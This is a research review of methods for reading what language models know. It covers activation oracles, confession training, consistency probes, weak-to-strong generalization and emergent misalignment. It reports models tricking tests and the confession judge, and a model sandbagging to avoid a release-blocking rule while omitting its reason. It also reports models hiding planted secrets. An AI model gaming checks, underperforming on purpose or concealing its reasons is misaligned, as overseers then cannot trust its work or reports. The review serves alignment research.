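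Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the target's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after the ones whose activations it saw. The researchers knew all these answers from the text. An oracle could therefore learn to read what the target represents, or it could recover the text from the activations and answer as any reader of the text would. The second strategy is close to that of the human simulator.

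A test can distinguish them only if it involves something that isn't in the text. One test used secret-keeping models of a kind introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). These models give hints about a secret word but never say it, and the word appears in neither their prompts nor their training data. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the target followed a hidden instruction that it received in code. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind.

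These scores show that an oracle can sometimes report what the target's answers conceal. But the researchers planted each secret, and a secret such as "gold" or "moon" needs no translation into human concepts. The oracle also answers when it is very uncertain, because nobody trained it to say so.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether earlier readers had used the activations to learn anything that wasn't already available from the text. They began with a common test that asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A reader trained on LatentQA was right 64 per cent of the time when it read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was right equally often when given only the text and the question. With another model, Ministral,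 the reader was right 61 per cent of the time, and the model given only the text and the question was right 68 per cent of the time.

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This did as well as the trained reader on most categories. A reader could therefore get these scores by reconstructing the text, though this doesn't prove that the trained reader did so.

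For a fairer test, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The reader had to infer the attributes from the target's activations on text that gave little more than a name. In one version of the data, the attributes fit common associations with the name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes. In a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

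| Attributes | Reader with activations (%) | Text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 32.7 | 15.2 |
| Shuffled | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 |

The reader did well only when someone could guess the answer from the name. Its shorter answers probably explain part of its lead in the first row, since the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens. After reading activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, it was more likely to give the original answer than the shuffled one, so it was answering from its own knowledge instead of the target's.

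The researchers then reversed the situation, using a reader that had learned the made-up facts and a target that hadn't. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the made-up answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Chance could explain the lower scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but probably not the highest.

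This kind of reader simulates itself instead of a human labeller. It extracts the text from the activations and answers using its own beliefs. This poses the same danger as a human simulator, because the answer doesn't depend on what the target represents.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained oracles on a similar set of people with shuffled attributes. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time with the open models and 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained open model scored about 5 per cent. Shuffling removes the clues in the name, and the oracles had never trained on these people, so the improvement seems to come from the activations. This suggests that readers can do some real translation, though the oracles still got most answers wrong.

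Some of those errors may have occurred because the facts were not present in the fine-tuned models' activations in a usable form. The models answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions.

The oracles' improvement doesn't overturn the result in the last row of the table, because their test used real foods, drinks and games. The made-up attributes are closest to the case of a predictor with concepts humans lack, since the reader had never seen the words for them. Li and colleagues found that, after training on similar data, a reader could identify such attributes in new people with 15 to 33 per cent accuracy. But developers can't train a reporter this way if they lack the concepts themselves.

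Reading a different kind of model is also difficult. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20 per cent on the six categories of fact, whereas Llama scored between 41 and 84 per cent when reading its own. Much of a reader's success may therefore come from starting as a copy of the target.

Training an oracle more on the target model does not always make it better at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles trained directly on the activations of secret-keeping models and finds that they can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could miss the information that the target was hiding.

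*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's latent state, instead of using a separate reader. This removes the mismatch between the reader's knowledge and the model's, but the persona could still learn either to report the latent state or to say what its trainers would believe.

### Confession training

OpenAI similarly trained GPT-5 to report on its own conduct. After answering a request, the model writes a *confession*, in which it lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did so, and mentions any doubts or conflicts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty and never penalises the main answer for what the model admits. While writing the confession, the model can draw on the internal values it computed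 for the answer, so it has the access a reporter needs.

Another language model judges the confession without knowing the right answer, so the model that confesses may learn to say what the judge will believe rather than the truth. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the "path of least resistance". A model that cheated on a task can easily show how it did so, and the judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

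They give an example in which a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests, so cheating gets the higher expected reward for the main answer. Denying that it cheated would also trick the confession's judge half the time. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty gets the higher expected reward for the confession.

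Their best evidence comes from training with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's true length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions. These became more accurate during training, and by the end the model almost always confessed when it had failed.

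The experiment shows that training with a labeller who is easy to fool doesn't always produce a model that fools her. It doesn't show that training leads to honesty when a lie would earn the same reward, because even a judge that counts badly can check a confession that points to a sentence, so the judge's belief tends to match the truth. The SmartVault's owner has no similar way to check the reporter's claim that nobody touched the diamond when the footage shows a diamond.

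In a wider set of evaluations, confession training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour when it had occurred. The result was worse on a test of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly. In this test, the model did so to avoid a rule that would block its release if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so because of the rule. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but the model left out its reason, which is harder for a judge to check than the answers themselves.

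### When an honest confession pays

The claim that honesty is easiest depends on how the judge responds. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and d the probability that it accepts a denial. If accepted confessions all earn the same reward, honesty has the higher expected reward only when

a > d

This is plausible for crude cheating, since the evidence is easy to present and a denial is easy to refute. In the discussion of the post, one critic described a subtler case, in which the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing some tampering but a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession down. Confessing then succeeds 95 per cent of the time (a) and staying silent succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time (d), so training favours silence.

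One of the post's authors replied that OpenAI was exploring judges with more computing power than the model, and heavy penalties for leaving tampering out of a confession. In the critic's example, if an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected honest one earns nothing, the penalty for a detected denial has to be more than 49 for honesty to pay:

0.95 > 0.999 − 0.001 × penalty

If the chance of detection were one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 50,000. If the judge could never detect the tampering, no penalty would be large enough. If the judge always accepted both the honest confession and the denial, the rewards would be equal and the outcome would again depend on the training procedure's inductive bias.

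Another participant suggested planting ways to cheat that the trainers know about but that would otherwise be very hard to detect, so that the judge could reward honest reports of them. Like labels from a trusted person who operates the vault, these reports cover only the kinds of cheating that people can think of, so the trainers still depend on the model to generalise to other kinds.

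## Experiments that change which solution training prefers

In most experiments with probes and activation oracles, researchers train a reporter in the ordinary way and then find out what it has learned. Other researchers have changed the loss or the structure of the model to see whether training finds a different solution to the same data, but few of their experiments involve a reporter attached to a separate predictor.

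### Consistency in place of labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear probe on a language model's activations without human labels, so the probe has no labelling mistakes to copy. The method, *contrast-consistent search*, requires only that the probe's answers be consistent.

The researchers write out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and run the model on both texts. The probe gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average of

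[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both are 0.5.

A probe could also get a low loss by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so in their evaluations they chose whichever reading was more accurate.

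On ten datasets and five language models, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The wrong answers mostly didn't lower the other models' accuracy, so the evidence that the method can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one comes from UnifiedQA alone.

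### Other features that are consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can achieve zero loss with answers that have nothing to do with the truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

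A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. If a probe's answer to a question differs from the one we want, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The sum of the two probabilities stays the same distance from one, so the consistency term doesn't change. With a corrected confidence term that treats high and low probabilities alike, the total loss doesn't change either. Given any probe and any set of answers, there is therefore a probe that gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

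The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all these solutions or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative and ended each one with a distracting word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting values could not.

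In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone supposedly agrees with. The researchers chose her opinion at random, and the probes learned to predict it instead of classifying the review. This closely resembles a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only be detecting whether the answer at the end of the text repeats the word Alice used.

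That explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which Alice's opinion on the test question never appears. In the prompt, Alice classifies texts by topic, but she misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes answered as Alice would about companies and still classified other topics well.

The consistency loss may not have contributed much to the original results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, doesn't use this loss, yet it made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation that it was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective in the original experiments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weakness in terms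 of salience: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

The method is therefore weak evidence for the much stricter consistency penalties that Christiano and colleagues proposed. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter conditions to have a similar problem, because another person's beliefs are also mostly consistent, and a language model benefits from representing many people's beliefs.

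### Copying a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the labeller but replaced the human with a small language model. They trained this weak supervisor on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model, or student, could copy the supervisor's mistakes or use its own knowledge of the task. To see how much it knew, the researchers trained another copy on the correct answers. They then calculated

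share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

where each name stands for that model's accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the student trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Here the two solutions do not have equal loss, because the labels contain the supervisor's errors and a student that copied the supervisor perfectly would fit the labels best. Even so, students trained in the ordinary way almost always outperformed their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, a base model from the GPT-4 family, the median share of the performance gap recovered on 22 language datasets was about 25 per cent. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the share was usually about 10 per cent.

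Burns, Izmailov and colleagues then added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Let s be the student's probability for "Yes" and w the supervisor's. Let ŝ be 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and let CE be the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. The loss becomes

(1 − α) CE(s, w) + α CE(s, ŝ)

Adding the extra term has the same effect as training the student towards a target of (1 − α)w + αŝ, where w is the supervisor's probability and ŝ is the student's own prediction converted to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. At that value, if the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Without the extra term, training would pull the student down to 0.3.

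The term raised the median share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It slightly harmed smaller students. It also depended on knowing the proportion of right answers, because the researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "Yes".

Most of the improvement came from students copying fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and a student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, the student must share the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10 per cent of the questions. Students trained without the confidence term often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. Adding the term reduced this agreement, mainly on questions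 the supervisor got wrong.

However, the term strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, whether or not it is true. If the student in the example had started at 0.2 instead of 0.8, its target would have been 0.075, further from the truth than the supervisor's 0.3. The method works when the pretrained model's initial answers are usually right. A reporter that begins by simulating a human would become more confident in the simulation.

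### When copying is easy

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. One likely reason is that a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. Human mistakes might be much easier for a powerful predictor to predict, because it has learned from data about people.

To imitate that situation, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues added a remark giving the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct," to every prompt. The student could now match the labels by repeating the remark. The average share of the gap recovered fell from roughly 20 per cent on the original tasks to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from roughly 80 to 4.6 per cent with the confidence term. Results with the confidence term varied a lot between tasks, and on several of them it still helped noticeably.

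A smaller experiment tested whether the structure of a supervisor's mistakes matters, apart from their number. The supervisor was a linear probe that used only some of a model's features. The student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels instead contained the same number of random mistakes, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

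These results support the worry that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people. In the SmartVault, though, the training labels can be correct, in which case copying the labeller gives no advantage in loss. Adding the remark also changes two things at once, since the labels contain mistakes and the prompt reveals them. An experiment closer to the owner's problem would show the student the labeller's opinion but train it only on examples where that opinion is right.

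In another experiment in the same paper, researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions to chess puzzles, using only puzzles below a certain difficulty. The fine-tuned models did better than the original ones over the whole test set, but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. This shows that correct labels on easy cases may not bring out better answers on hard ones. It doesn't show that the models had learned to play like weaker players, because they might have failed on the hard puzzles for lack of skill.

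The students in the language experiments had also read a great deal of human text about tasks like these, an advantage that a SmartVault might lack. The researchers partly addressed this with image models pretrained without any labels, although the task still used categories that people use. They trained a linear probe on one of these models with labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent. The probe reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when it trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42 per cent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels.

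In later work, the confidence term helped less. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that it only slightly improved students from the GPT-2 series on data about harmless responses. This doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4, because the paper gave the term a weight of just 0.2 to suit its small batches, and the original experiments had also found little benefit for small students. A different change to the loss helped more consistently. Ordinary cross-entropy averages the student's log-probabilities, weighted by the supervisor's probabilities. The paper instead averaged the supervisor's log-probabilities, weighted by the student's probabilities. This heavily penalises the student for favouring an answer to which the supervisor gives a very low probability, but penalises it less for being more certain than the supervisor.

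### Training heads that disagree

A third approach is to look for several solutions at once and choose between them later. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several output heads that share most of their parameters. Every head is trained to fit the labelled photographs, but also to give different answers from the other heads on a second, unlabelled set that includes new combinations, such as cows on sand.

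If fᵢ is the i-th head, training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. D measures how far the proportions of a head's answers on the unlabelled data are from those the developers expect. This term prevents a head from giving the same answer to everything.

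Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because two heads could both recognise the background but give opposite answers on the unlabelled photographs. Each head's answer would then completely determine the other's, so their mutual information would be high.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the labelled set, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4 per cent, while an ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8 per cent. Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0 per cent. Training several models separately had apparently produced the same solution more than once, and the same could happen in an ensemble of reporters whose members differ only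 by chance.

The method did less well on a standard benchmark of celebrity photographs, in which the misleading feature usually but not always matches the label. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0 per cent. A rival method reached 81.1 per cent when tuned with group labels, but 40.6 per cent when tuned without them.

Training the heads doesn't reveal which one is right. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to find out:

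1. Label the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.
2. Label some of these examples at random, which takes more labels because the heads agree on many of them.
3. Inspect which part of the input each head uses. In one dataset, each input joined a picture of a digit to a picture of a vehicle, and a visualisation showed that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle.

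On the digit-and-vehicle data, a single label from the first method was enough to choose between the solutions. One label would also be enough to choose between a translator and a human simulator, but it would have to come from a scene with tampering that the labeller can't detect, and the SmartVault's owner has no such label. The third method needs no new labels, but the owner must recognise which internal values represent the diamond and which represent the footage or a human's belief.

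He could keep both heads and reject any plan that either one labels unsafe. This works only if one head is a translator, and the mutual-information term may not produce one. In an invented example, the diamond is safe and looks safe in 45 per cent of the unlabelled scenes, is gone and looks gone in another 45 per cent, and is gone but looks safe in 10 per cent. The translator and the simulator then agree in 90 per cent of the scenes, and their mutual information is about 0.62 bits. Two heads with unrelated answers can have a lower total loss, even if neither is a translator.

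Besides undetected thefts, the unlabelled set needs scenes in which the diamond is safe but appears to be missing. Without them, the simulator answers "Yes" whenever the translator does, so their answers can't be independent unless one of them always gives the same answer. Making undetected thefts more common doesn't change this. The digit-and-vehicle data included every combination of the two features, so they were independent by design.

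### Narrow and general solutions to the same fine-tuning data

A language model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can also fit its training data in two ways. It could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers about everything. Researchers have found that models often learn something like the general solution, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They first noticed it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

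Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. According to an independent post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that the general solution consistently gets a lower loss on the narrow data. Training would therefore favour the general solution even without any bias towards simple or general rules.

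As with errors in the labels, a penalty can change the outcome only if it outweighs the difference in loss. Suppose developers penalise the model for changing its answers to questions outside medicine. Let L be its loss on the medical data and D its divergence from the original model on other questions, so that training minimises L + λD. In an invented example, the general solution has L = 0.50 and D = 2, while the narrow one has L = 0.52 and D = 0.1. The narrow solution has the lower total only if

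λ > 0.02 / 1.9 ≈ 0.011

This penalty works because the developers already have a model that answers other questions well, so they only have to keep the new one close to it, without labelling those questions. The SmartVault's owner could also collect scenes outside the training set, but he has no trusted reporter for the new one to stay close to. If he used a reporter trained in the ordinary way and it was a human simulator, the penalty would preserve the simulation.

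The general solution may also be less general than its name suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models from several families on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations. They gave each model 822 prompts that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They also measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

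The first figure comes from the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Another language model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with a human's (a correlation of 0.60).

The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting the examples in another format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

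If format and length can affect how far a harmful behaviour spreads, a penalty may seem to work because of some incidental feature of the data. Developers would have to repeat the comparison with the same content in different forms.

### Removing a concept during training

*Concept-ablation fine-tuning* changes what the model can use while it learns, instead of adding a term to the loss. Developers first find a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept. Let d be a vector of length 1 in that direction and h the activation vector. Throughout fine-tuning, they replace h with

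h′ = h − (h · d)d

This removes the component of h along the unwanted direction d, so gradient descent can't lower the loss by relying on that component. For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the remaining vector is (0, 4).

The developers must choose the right direction, and one taken from a similar model may not work. Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned. They removed these directions after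 fine-tuning rather than during it, but developers have the same problem of finding the right direction in both cases.

To discourage human simulation, developers would remove a direction that represents what a human believes. They might find it using scenes where someone is plainly mistaken, since that person's belief differs from the truth. Removing it could stop a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, but it wouldn't stop the reporter from learning its own.

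### How close these come to the proposed penalties

None of these experiments applies a penalty proposed in 2021 or 2022, as designed, to a reporter that could become either a translator or a human simulator. The closest is a brief test by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, who increased weight decay to discourage students from imitating their supervisors. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and fine-tuning with LoRA. None of the three methods brought a significant improvement.

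This is only slight evidence against the complexity penalty. The researchers didn't fully tune these methods, and they note that regularisation might matter more when the student can imitate the labels well, which their student could not do. Weight decay during fine-tuning also penalises something quite different from the number of bits in a translator.

They also tried a simple consistency penalty. The student rephrased each question, and an added loss penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This didn't help on the datasets they tried. A human simulator would probably avoid the penalty anyway, since people usually give the same answer to a rephrased question.

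The proposal to train a sequence of reporters has a closer counterpart. The researchers used a small model to supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next, instead of having the small model supervise a very large one directly. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved the results on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little in preliminary tests on the language datasets and not at all with reward models. Each model passed on its labels, whereas the 2022 proposals would penalise the change from each reporter to the next. The experiment also used ordinary models of increasing size, so it didn't include the proposals' counterexample, a predictor that acquires a completely new way of making predictions.

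These experiments include nothing comparable to the penalties on a reporter's running time, the number of activations it reads, or the number of predictors it works with. To test those penalties, researchers would need a predictor for which they can control how long translation and simulation take, as in the Game of Life example. They could then train reporters with and without each penalty and see whether the preferred solution changes at the size the argument implies.
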